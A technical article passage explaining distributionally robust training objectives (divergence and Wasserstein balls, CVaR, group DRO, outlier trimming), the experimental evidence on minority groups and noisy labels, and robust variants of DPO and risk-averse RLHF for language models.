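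Regularisation that penalises large parameters can make the new objective's classifier permanently different from that of ordinary ERM, but only if the penalty is strong. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a regularised wide regression network still gets its training error below δ, its predictions differ from those of ordinary ERM by at most order √δ. In a test on six images, ERM, fixed weights and group DRO reached the same solution with a penalty of 0.1. With a penalty of 10, their solutions differed and none fitted the data perfectly. Byrd and Lipton found that such a penalty restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, didn't. They object that the strength of the penalty then partly determines how much the weights count, although it has no obvious connection to the intended weighting.

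Another option is to train fewer parameters. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting when only the last layer of a network is retrained and that layer has too few parameters to fit every example. Some losses then stay above zero, and the loss weights determine the trade-off between them.

Taking the worst case over groups can still leave the classifier unchanged, because a flexible network can also fit every training example from a small group. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), group DRO can still produce a classifier about as biased as ERM's. One adjustment adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n training examples, where C is a constant. This gives small groups more weight even when their training losses are low, but Zhai and colleagues' argument implies that the effect lasts only with early stopping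 or strong regularisation.

### Cases the data do not contain

An f-divergence ball only reweights the observed data, so it cannot add foggy images to a driving dataset that has none, whatever its radius. *Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2022) gives this as a reason to prefer Wasserstein balls, which can include altered versions of the data.

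The Wasserstein distance is an example of an *optimal transport cost*, the lowest average cost of moving probability from one distribution to another. The user specifies the cost c(z, z′) of turning example z into z′. The dual formula for the worst case over a transport ball of radius ε is

inf over λ > 0 of λε + E_P[sup over z′ of X(z′) − λc(z, z′)],

where X(z′) is the model's loss on z′. Each training example now needs its own search for a damaging alteration. This is the idea behind *adversarial training*, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs.

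*Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences* (Birrell and Shen, 2026) studies a combination of the two approaches. The combined divergence reweights P into an intermediate distribution M, then moves M's probability to reach Q. Its value is the lowest possible total, over all choices of M, of D_f(M, P) and the transport cost from M to Q. The resulting risk measure has the same dual formula as an ordinary divergence risk measure, except that X̃, the supremum inside the transport formula, replaces the loss X, with the same λ in both places. Training therefore alters each example and then gives more weight to those whose altered versions have the highest losses.

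Birrell and Shen prove that, at a fixed radius, the lowest robust loss on a sample approaches the lowest robust loss under P as the sample grows. The probability that the gap between the two exceeds an allowance for the complexity of the model class by a given amount falls exponentially with the sample size. Their result for the combined divergence covers only classification. It assumes that the losses are bounded and change at a limited rate as the input changes, and that alterations never change the label.

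The main drawback is computation. For a neural network, finding the worst alteration is itself a non-convex problem, which training can usually solve only approximately. Yu and colleagues avoid this for certain linear models, including logistic regression, by rewriting the problem as a convex–concave one. The user also has to choose a measure of the size of a change under which the expected changes are small. Fog may alter every pixel of an image and so count as a very large change under a measure that adds up pixel differences.

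Under the 0–1 loss, collapse still occurs when the data can also be moved. Suppose the transport cost is zero for changes up to a fixed distance and infinite for larger ones. Then X̃ is 1 if some change within that distance makes the model wrong and 0 otherwise, so the combined risk is φ applied to the share of examples for which such a change exists. The transport part can change which classifier is best, because it counts correct predictions close to the boundary as errors. The reweighting part again leaves the order of the classifiers unchanged, apart from ties.

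## What have experiments found about shifted data, minority groups and bad labels?

In many experiments, training on a divergence risk measure raised accuracy for the group on which the model did worst, though it usually lowered average accuracy somewhat. But the researchers often chose the settings using validation examples labeled by group, and the gain can disappear without those group labels. Wrong labels in the data also cause problems, because a method that gives more weight to large losses also gives more weight to mislabeled examples.

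### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues made an early case for the method in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018). They consider a service, such as a speech recogniser, whose owner regularly retrains it on its users' data. If it works badly for people with a minority accent, more of them stop using it. The next training set then contains fewer of them, and the retrained model works even worse for them.

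ERM can start this loop even when two groups are equally large and equally well served. Suppose the model predicts a single number for everyone, the correct value is −1 for one group and 1 for the other, and the loss is the squared error. A share exp(−loss) of each group returns for the next round, and the same number of new users joins each group. Predicting 0 gives everyone a loss of 1. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the prediction moves towards that group's value, its loss falls, and more of its members stay. The difference in size then grows by about 10% per round, until the model predicts almost exactly the larger group's value.

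Hashimoto and colleagues replace the average loss with the worst case over a chi-squared ball. They set the ball's radius to (1/a − 1)², where a is the smallest group's share of the users. When a is below one half, this radius is larger than it needs to be to cover the group. At a = 0.2, for example, it is 16, but 4 would be enough. They prove that no group's share falls below a if the robust loss stays low enough in every round, but they concede that this condition is hard to check in practice.

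One simulation used linear classifiers trained on two groups of points. One boundary was accurate for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. Under ERM, one group quickly lost accuracy after about 300 rounds in most runs. The robust method, set for a = 0.2, kept accuracy for the minority at about 80%. It ignored every example whose correct label got a probability above 39% (a log loss below 0.95).

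Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a user study of text autocompletion. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, using five mixes of the two dialects. For each mix, they trained one model with ERM and one with the robust method. A thousand paid participants each retyped ten tweets in one of the dialects with one model's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it.

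The researchers then simulated how the user base would change. For speakers of the minority dialect, the robust method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both fell slightly for the majority. If retention and the number of newcomers per round stay constant, a group with 85% retention eventually becomes twice as large as it would with 70%.

This is evidence about real people's reactions, but only indirect evidence about the feedback loop. Participants did not necessarily speak the dialect they typed, and they stated an intention to return without having to act on it. Under the robust method, the minority dialect scored higher than the majority dialect. Participants' comments suggested that they valued completing slang more than completing common words, so the training loss didn't quite measure what they cared about.

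### Typed digits, crime rates and dog breeds

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* tests whether the method helps with rare kinds of input when the training data doesn't mark them. Duchi and Namkoong replaced a few of 60,000 handwritten digits with typed ones and trained linear classifiers on features from a neural network. The table compares ERM with the robust method, using a chi-squared ball of radius 100 (50 in their convention), which is large enough to cover any group that makes up 1% of the data. Each cell gives the percentage error on typed digits, first for ERM and then for the robust method.

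| Typed share of training data | All typed digits | Typed 9 | Typed 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.4 / 16.8 | 30.1 / 26.0 | 35.6 / 38.4 |
| 0.17% | 11.1 / 9.5 | 19.0 / 10.8 | 19.7 / 12.8 |
| 1% | 6.0 / 5.2 | 10.7 / 5.8 | 8.0 / 8.0 |
| 10% | 2.1 / 0.6 | 3.4 / 0.6 | 1.8 / 0.4 |

The robust method raised errors on handwritten digits by at most 0.2 percentage points. Its improvement was small when the training data contained no typed digits, and it then did worse on the digit 6, as one would expect of a method that can only reweight its training examples.

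In a second test, Duchi and Namkoong predicted violent crime rates for about 2,100 communities. They compared the robust method, using a chi-squared ball, with three standard penalties on large parameters (lasso, ridge and elastic net) over 50 random splits of the data. The robust method had a similar or slightly higher median error and a much lower maximum error.

Their third task was to recognise 120 breeds of dog, with five guesses per photograph. Accuracy on the hardest breed rose from 3% to 17%, and overall accuracy rose from 28% to 38%. The overall gain is unexpected, because the method is meant to give up some average performance to do better on the hardest examples. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the robust objective also acted as ordinary regularisation, and say it is hard to draw conclusions from this experiment.

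### What group labels add

If the groups are labelled, the learner can minimise the highest average loss in any group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues studied this method, called *group DRO*, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They used three datasets in which most examples share a misleading pattern. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear in front of water, and only 56 of 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and words such as "never" are unusually common in the contradictions.

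The next table shows test accuracy in percent, first on average and then for the worst group.

| Dataset | ERM, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, full training | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3 / 60.0 | 93.8 / 6.7 | 97.4 / 76.9 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.6 / 25.0 | 94.7 / 41.1 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.8 / 66.0 | 82.0 / 66.4 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

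With full training, the networks fit almost every training example, and group DRO did not improve worst-group accuracy over ERM on CelebA and improved it very little on MultiNLI. With early stopping, group DRO gained a lot. On Waterbirds, it beat ERM with the same early stopping by 79 points and fully trained ERM by 26 points. The 26-point gain is the fairer comparison, because early-stopped ERM had only 6.7% accuracy on the worst group and nobody would choose it over the fully trained model. Against the better of the two ERM models, early-stopped group DRO gained 47 points on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

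Sagawa and colleagues chose groups because they thought a general divergence ball could make a model too pessimistic by preparing it for implausible distributions. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) tested how much of group DRO's gain is possible without group labels on the training data. The method trains an ERM model for a limited time, then trains a second model with many copies of the training examples that the first got wrong. On the same three datasets and CivilComments, a set of online comments that may be toxic, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. Compared with ERM, worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 4.2 points.

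CVaR training had clearly lower worst-group accuracy than the method of Liu and colleagues. Both methods give more weight to examples with high losses, but CVaR chooses these examples again at every step, while Liu and colleagues choose them once. Liu and colleagues still needed a small validation set with group labels, which they found essential, to decide how long to train the first model and how many times to repeat the examples it got wrong.

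*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) argues that CVaR's tail share, 1 − α, has to be close to the smallest group's share of the data, so tuning it requires a wider search, which can give unreliable results when the validation set is small.

### What bad labels do

Suppose 1% of the training examples are mislabeled and all have high losses. CVaR at level 0.9 then raises their total weight from 1% to 10%.

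Before their work on generalised reweighting, Zhai, Dan and colleagues compared CVaR and chi-squared training with ERM in *DORO* (2021). They used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. Both methods were less accurate than ERM, on average and for the worst of four overlapping groups based on race and sex. The robust loss fell steadily during training, so the optimisation was working, but test accuracy jumped up and down.

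Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 training cases with the highest losses under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 cases. On the remaining data, both robust methods were stable and performed well. This alone doesn't show that bad data caused the earlier problems, since the procedure also removes cases that are genuine but hard. For a more direct test, they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. ERM became only slightly worse, while both robust methods became much worse and unstable again.

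### Dropping the largest losses first

*DORO* ("distributional and outlier robust optimization") addresses this problem by discarding a small share δ of the data before taking the worst case. The new risk is the lowest divergence risk achievable by removing a share δ of the probability, which in practice means removing the largest losses. For CVaR on CelebA, Zhai and colleagues used batches of 400 images with δ = 0.005 and a tail share of 20%. At each step, the method drops the two images with the highest losses and trains on the next 80 or so.

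In the second section's ten-loss sample, setting δ = 0.1 removes the loss of 11 and lowers every divergence risk to 1. The trimmed risk is also no longer coherent, because it can violate subadditivity. In the first section's example, two components each break down with probability 4%, so trimming 5% gives each a risk of 0. But the chance that at least one breaks down is 7.84%, so their total still has a positive risk. As a result, a convex loss no longer guarantees a convex training problem.

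The table shows average and then worst-group test accuracy, in percent, for models that Zhai and colleagues selected using group labels. CelebA and CivilComments each have 16 overlapping groups.

| Dataset | ERM | CVaR | CVaR, trimmed | Chi-squared | Chi-squared, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 69.4 / 69.1 | 67.9 / 67.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 82.2 / 68.3 |
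| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.5 / 68.0 | 90.1 / 65.6 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

Without trimming, the robust methods clearly beat ERM on the worst group only on CelebA, where their average accuracy fell sharply (to 82.8% for CVaR). About 85% of the CelebA training images show people who aren't blond, so a classifier that always predicted "not blond" would have a similar average accuracy, with 0% on its worst group. Trimming recovered most of the lost average accuracy for CVaR but none of it for chi-squared. On COMPAS, the trimmed methods beat ERM by less than half a point.

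The best tail share on CelebA was between 10% and 25%, far above the 0.8% that would match the smallest group. Batch size may be one reason, because 0.8% of a batch of 400 is only about three images. Zhai and colleagues guess that about 0.5% of the data are bad, or about two images per batch, so bad data could make up most of such a small tail.

### Choosing a model without group labels

Zhai and colleagues saved a model after every pass over the data and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This selection matters a lot for methods whose accuracy varies widely between passes. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of successive CVaR models had a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 9 for ERM. Picking a good model from such a run requires group labels.

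They therefore repeated the model selection on CelebA without group labels. The table compares the original selection rule with choosing the model that has the highest average validation accuracy. In this test, CVaR has level 0.8 and chi-squared has radius 16.

| Training method | Chosen with group labels | Chosen by average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.0 / 53.9 | 95.7 / 45.8 |
| CVaR | 95.5 / 49.9 | 95.7 / 39.3 |
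| CVaR, trimmed | 92.9 / 72.2 | 95.6 / 45.4 |
| Chi-squared | 82.4 / 63.4 | 90.7 / 20.7 |
| Chi-squared, trimmed | 80.7 / 65.4 | 90.1 / 22.1 |

Without group labels, no robust method beat ERM on the worst group. Choosing the model with the lowest CVaR, with or without trimming, didn't change that. With group labels, CVaR did worse than ERM at level 0.8 but much better at level 0.9.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that the robust methods need better selection rules, not that ERM is the better method. They also point out that Hu and colleagues' result on the 0–1 loss limits any selection rule that ignores group membership. For some possible groups, such a rule does no better than choosing by average accuracy, so a useful rule has to assume something about the groups.

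Class labels, which every classification dataset has, may sometimes be enough for choosing a model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, found that choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class was surprisingly effective. In simulations, Duchi and Namkoong found support for a similar rule for regression. They sorted the examples by the value to be predicted, divided them into five groups, and chose the settings with the lowest loss on the worst group. This improved predictions for a hidden minority of 10% with little harm to average performance. In another simulation, they tuned on 100 extra examples from a moderately unusual group, and the chosen settings also worked well for a more extreme group that never appeared in the training data.

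### Broader comparisons

Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods, including CVaR training and group DRO, on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, and trained more than 10,000 models. They distinguish four problems: a misleading correlation between an attribute and the class, a rare attribute, a rare class, and an attribute that is missing from the training data. The methods improved worst-group accuracy for some of these problems but not others, so success on Waterbirds or CelebA doesn't show that a method will help on other datasets.

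Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy can do worse on other measures, such as precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a disease. One model finds 25 of them and raises 5 false alarms, and another finds 45 and raises 95 false alarms. The second model's accuracy on its worst class is 90%, compared with 50% for the first, but its precision is 32%, compared with 83%. Which model is better depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

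For tables of numbers and categories, the usual baseline is an ensemble of decision trees. *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees* (2022) reports that these ensembles are surprisingly robust when the mix of subgroups changes, although they train on an ordinary loss. They also need less tuning and less computation to train. The same study describes robust and fairness-enhancing methods as "metric-brittle", because models tuned for one measure often do badly on another, such as worst-group accuracy. On this kind of data, a robust neural network therefore needs to be compared with tree ensembles, not only with an ERM neural network.

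More recent baselines are slightly better, but a large gap remains between average and worst-group scores. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares methods on five tabular datasets. An ERM neural network has an average score of 72.1 and a worst-group score of 44.7. XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, reaches 72.9 and 46.0, and TabICL, a model pretrained for tabular data, reaches 73.6 and 47.5. The three worst-group scores are within 3 points of each other, but each is 26 to 27 points below the same model's average. The order also varies by dataset. For example, the neural network has a higher worst-group score than XGBoost on the Bank data, at 42.0 versus 33.9.

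Two benchmarks, TableShift and WhyShift, use shifts between real datasets instead of groups within one dataset. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) introduced the first because research on shifts had paid little attention to tabular data. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) uses both benchmarks to test a pretrained tabular model. WhyShift includes changes in the inputs alone and changes in how the label depends on them. Divergence methods reweight whole examples, inputs and labels together, so the ball covers both kinds of change. Duchi and Namkoong note that this makes the method more conservative than methods that allow only the inputs to change. When only the inputs change, a divergence method guards unnecessarily against changes in how the label depends on them.

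### A real tail or bad data?

Trimming works if the largest losses come from errors, and does harm if they come from people or events that the model should handle. The two situations can produce exactly the same data. Suppose model B from the first section, which loses 100 on one case in 100 and nothing otherwise, is compared with a model that always loses 10. If the bad case is real, model B's CVaR at level 0.95 is 20, so the constant model is better by 10. If the bad case is a recording error, model B never loses anything and is better by 10. If we know only that up to 1% of the data may be wrong, we can't tell which is true, so either model could be the worse choice by 10.

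Zhai and colleagues use this construction to show that their guarantees have the best possible dependence on the share of bad data. If the losses have a bounded fourth moment, a share δ of bad data can raise the true CVaR of the trained model above the lowest attainable value by an amount of order δ^(3/4). For the chi-squared risk, the order is δ^(1/4). With 1% bad data, these factors are about 0.03 for CVaR and 0.32 for the chi-squared risk, so errors have a larger effect on the measure that is more sensitive to the tail.

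On CelebA, trimming 0.5% of the training images removes about 814 of them. The smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images, so it would lose more than half if all the trimmed images came from it. As the trimmed share increased, worst-group accuracy rose to a peak at 0.5% and then fell, but finding that peak required group labels.

Later work has kept *DORO*'s idea of trimming. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same kind of filter to a Bayesian version of DRO. Its convergence result assumes that removing the worst-fitting observations eventually eliminates the effect of the outliers. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) argues that the *DORO* algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean.

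Bad data don't always have large losses. Suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution in 100 dimensions, and the loss is the squared distance from the estimated mean. At the true mean, genuine points typically have a loss of about 100. If 5% of the data are bad points at a single location 10 away from the true mean, they also have a loss of 100. They move the average by 0.5, but a filter based only on individual losses would not single them out.

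Further information can help separate errors from a real tail. The most direct method is to check the examples that the filter would drop, which is feasible for 814 images. A second, independent set of labels for a random sample would give an estimate of the error rate, and so an upper limit for δ. Features help too, because members of a neglected group often resemble one another, while random labelling mistakes are scattered. But features don't help against deliberate tampering, since Hashimoto and colleagues warn that an adversary can easily create a group of high-loss examples that looks like a minority.

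### When each loss belongs to a person

Fröhlich and Williamson treat the choice of tail sensitivity as an ethical one when each loss belongs to a person. The risk measure then determines how much everyone else should give up to spare the worst-off, and tuning for accuracy can't show what amount is right. Suppose one person in 100 loses 100 under model B and the rest lose nothing, while the alternative is an equal loss for everybody. Under each risk measure, the equal loss is better only if it is below model B's risk, which in the first section's table ranges from 1 for the average to 20 for CVaR at level 0.95.

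Hashimoto and colleagues connect their method with John Rawls's difference principle, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off group. They acknowledge that objections to the principle also apply to their method. Some critics consider the principle extremely risk-averse, and others object that it concerns an abstract worst-off group instead of actual individuals or demographic groups. Another view, associated with John Harsanyi, is to maximise total welfare but count each further gain for a person as worth less than the one before.

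Trimming also raises an ethical problem, because the method ignores the people whose losses it drops. If the filter misclassifies minority members' data as errors, it excludes people the method was meant to protect.

Hashimoto and colleagues consider their approach unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions. Fairness in these decisions depends on causes, which a method based on losses alone can't identify. The examples that receive the most weight may also have little to do with groups that have historically suffered discrimination. By this standard, COMPAS can be used to test how the algorithms behave, but good results on it wouldn't justify using the algorithms to make decisions about defendants.

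## How are these objectives used in training language models?

Developers use divergence balls in two ways when they adapt a language model to human preferences. In the first, the ball contains data distributions that the model may be used on after training, and developers aim for a low loss on the worst of them. In the second, the ball contains the models that training may produce, and developers aim for one with a high score. The mathematics is the same, but a heavy tail makes the first method too cautious and the second not cautious enough.

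### Learning from pairs of answers

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns from these comparisons to score answers. The language model, called the *policy*, then trains to get high scores. A KL penalty with weight β keeps it close to the model it started from, the *base model*.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to exp(reward/β). Each policy therefore implies a reward, up to a constant that cancels when we compare two answers to one prompt. Let π be the policy, π₀ the base model, a the preferred answer and b the rejected one. The margin is

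m = β (log π(a)/π₀(a) − log π(b)/π₀(b)),

and DPO minimises the average of log(1 + exp(−m)). This is the log loss of a classifier that predicts which answer the labeller preferred. It is 0.69 at the start, when m = 0. With β = 0.1, making a ten times as likely and b a tenth as likely lowers it to 0.49.

Minimising the average loss fits the policy to the preferences of the people who labelled the data. Users may live elsewhere, speak differently or want different things, and their tastes change after the data is collected.

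### A ball around whole examples

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) replaces the average DPO loss with its worst case over a ball of distributions around the joint distribution of the prompt, the two answers and the label. KLDPO uses the KL divergence to define the ball, and WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance.

Suppose 70% of the comparisons favour the shorter answer, but users would be evenly split. Reweighting the data to 50% gives a distribution with a KL divergence of about 0.09 from the original, so a ball of that radius includes it. If every comparison favoured the shorter answer, no radius would be enough. Likewise, when a pair has only one label, KLDPO can't account for users who would choose the other answer. It can only give more weight to other examples in which labellers had unusual preferences.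 A Wasserstein ball can also alter the examples themselves.

For policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features (up to normalisation), Xu and colleagues prove that the error of the robust parameters falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of training examples. The rate for ordinary DPO is n^(−1/2), so halving the error bound takes 16 times as much data for the robust method and 4 times as much for ordinary DPO. The proof assumes that every distribution in the ball covers the features well. The bound for KLDPO also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss.

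The implemented algorithms are approximations. KLDPO weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), with τ fixed. This fixes the penalty coefficient λ from the second section, whereas the theory fixes the radius. At τ = 0.05, an example whose loss is higher by 0.1 gets 7.4 times the weight. At τ = 0.005, the value used for some larger models, it gets about 485 million times the weight, so a few examples get nearly all the weight unless the losses are almost equal.

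WDPO adds a penalty proportional to the root-mean-square gradient of the loss with respect to the example. The result that justifies this penalty assumes a radius that shrinks like 1/√n, which suits sampling error better than a change in users' preferences.

In the most direct test of shifted preferences, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on comparisons from an artificial judge that mostly rewarded fear in a text, then shifted the judge's preference towards anger. DPO did best when the mix of fear and anger was close to the one used in training, but became much worse as the mix changed, while both robust methods stayed stable. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives from ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five evaluation scores, including three that were not used in training. Artificial judges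 supplied the preferences in both tests, so neither test measures a difference between real groups of people.

They also trained larger Llama models on ArmoRM's overall score and ran six standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | 3B, DPO | 3B, KLDPO | 8B, DPO | 8B, KLDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
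| Mathematics (MATH) | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Multistep reasoning (MUSR) | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.37 |

The largest gains are in mathematics and following instructions, but DPO's mathematics score is lower for the 8B model than for the 3B model, which suggests that DPO damaged the larger one. The comparison doesn't include the models before preference training, so it can't show whether KLDPO improved them or only harmed them less than DPO did. The very small τ is consistent with less harm, because it concentrates training on few examples, which may change the model less.

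### Fresh answers in every round

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, by Sahu and Wells, starts from a method called REBEL in which the current policy writes two new answers to each prompt in every round. A reward function r scores them. With a step size s, the update looks for a new policy π′ such that

(1/s)(log π′(a)/π(a) − log π′(b)/π(b)) ≈ r(a) − r(b),

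and it minimises the squared difference between the two sides. Sahu and Wells take the worst case of this squared error over a KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein ball. The KL version reweights the examples exponentially, the chi-squared version needs a one-dimensional search, and the Wasserstein version adds a gradient penalty.

The ball contains distributions close to the training distribution of prompts and scored pairs of answers. Reweighting these examples helps if users ask different questions from those in training, but it can't correct a reward function that gives every pair the wrong score for a new group of users.

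The choice of divergence may matter more for squared errors than for DPO's loss, which grows only linearly when the policy strongly favors the wrong response. Squared errors have heavier tails. For example, the squared Laplace errors in the third section have an infinite KL risk but a finite chi-squared risk.

Under assumptions similar to those of Xu and colleagues, Sahu and Wells prove that the squared error of the parameters falls like d/n, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters. They show that KLDPO and WDPO also achieve this rate, so the slower rate came from the earlier proof, not the methods. Their own method still has better constants because it uses a squared error, which has the same curvature everywhere. The log loss is nearly flat for confident predictions (at a margin of 8, its curvature is about 1/750 of its curvature at zero), which makes the parameters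 hard to estimate. They repeat the emotion and ArmoRM tests, add a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and report better results than earlier robust and ordinary methods.

### A ball around each label

A ball around whole examples can put its weight on prompts that almost nobody writes. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, consider this too conservative. Their method, DPO-PRO, trusts the prompts and answers and doubts only the label. For each pair, let q be the estimated probability that people prefer the first answer. The true probability may be any p with

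(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) ≤ ε,

which is a chi-squared ball of radius ε around a single yes-or-no label. The worst p lies √(εq(1 − q)) away from q, on the side that contradicts the policy, unless it reaches 0 or 1 first. The two possible losses of a pair differ by exactly |m|, so DPO-PRO adds a penalty of √(εq(1 − q))·|m| to the DPO loss. This is the second section's mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, applied to each pair separately.

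At ε = 0.1, a pair with q = 0.9 has a worst-case probability of 0.81, so the ideal policy is less confident on that pair than under DPO. If q is between about 0.35 and 0.65, the worst case crosses one half, so the ideal margin is zero and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

DPO-PRO therefore needs an estimate of q for each pair, which can come from several human votes, repeated queries to a language model judge, or a reward model's scores. With a single yes-or-no label, q is 0 or 1, so the penalty is zero and the method is identical to DPO. To keep some robustness in that case, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing 1 with a slightly smaller number and 0 with a slightly larger one.

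They trained a model of about 3 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 comparisons, after flipping a share of the preferences. The table gives the percentage of the model's answers that beat the dataset's preferred answer, first according to a reward model and then according to GPT-4o-mini. DrDPO, by Wu and colleagues, is an earlier robust method that uses a KL ball.

| Flipped | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO, ε = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ε = 0.1 |
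|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8 / 43.8 | 29.4 / 44.9 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.2 / 40.3 |
| 30% | 28.2 / 36.2 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 27.0 / 33.5 |
| 60% | 21.8 / 27.0 | 21.4 / 25.5 | 22.0 / 28.8 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO leads at every noise level when the reward model evaluates the answers, but their figures show both rival methods ahead at 30% noise. At 60% noise, DPO-PRO does better than DPO because it doesn't learn from the misleading data. More than half of the preferences are flipped, so the data favour the worse answer, and every q lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With ε = 0.1, DPO-PRO's objective is then lowest when the policy stays at the base model.

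A second test used a maternal health programme that must direct a limited number of phone calls to the people who need them most. A Llama model turned priorities written in plain language into reward functions for a scheduling algorithm. Without label noise, DPO won 55% of comparisons against the reward functions in the data, and DPO-PRO won 35%. With 30% label noise, DPO won 45% and DPO-PRO won 64%. Robustness might explain why worse labels would hurt DPO-PRO less than DPO, but not why DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled, so the results may vary too much by chance to rank the methods.

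*TPO* (2026) takes a worst case at three levels, first over the label of each pair, then over small changes to the prompt's numerical representation, and finally over the weights of predefined groups. Each level covers a different shift and adds a radius that someone has to choose.

### Avoiding the worst answers

A training objective can also be risk-averse about the policy's own randomness. A policy may give 99 harmless answers to a prompt and one dangerous answer, and its average reward can still be high. Risk-averse RLHF, by Chaudhary and colleagues (2024), maximises the average reward of the worst share of a policy's answers to each prompt, after subtracting the KL penalty. This is CVaR with rewards in place of losses. The ball surrounds the policy's own distribution of answers. The trainer can sample from that distribution at will, so the motive is risk aversion rather than doubt about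 the data.

The tail share is normally fixed during training. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make it an input, so that users can choose how cautious the model is after training. In each training step, they draw a tail share at random, sample several answers, and update the policy together with a small network that predicts the CVaR threshold. Adding 1% more parameters was enough to make the policy adjustable.

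The table compares their model with two fixed-share models on tail shares outside the training set. Each entry is the average score of the worst answers that make up the given share, and higher is better. The first task is to avoid harmful answers, and the second is to continue film reviews positively.

| Task and tail share | Trained on the worst 10% | Trained on the worst 90% | Adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
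| Safety, worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 | 8.54 |
| Safety, worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 | 9.19 |
| Reviews, worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| Reviews, worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

On the safety task, training on the worst 10% was better at both shares, with no visible trade-off. On the reviews, it improved the worst answers but lowered the broader average. The review scores have standard deviations of about 0.2 over five runs. All these figures come from automatic scoring of Pythia-70M, a very small model. Liu and colleagues also used a much larger language model as a judge, which gave a similar ordering, and repeated the experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters.

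In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer and give a reward of 1 or 0. A worst case over the answers to one prompt then depends only on the error rate, as in the section on unchanged classifiers, but it can still change how much each prompt counts. Recent methods mostly use the worst case to focus training on difficult prompts. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by current difficulty and minimises the entropic risk of the groups' average losses. On a set of 14,100 reasoning problems, the share solved at least once in eight attempts rose by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% over the standard method for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. A second version gave difficult prompts more attempts within the same total budget, without reweighting them, and gained 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. Much of the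 benefit may therefore come from practising hard problems, whether through larger weights or more attempts.

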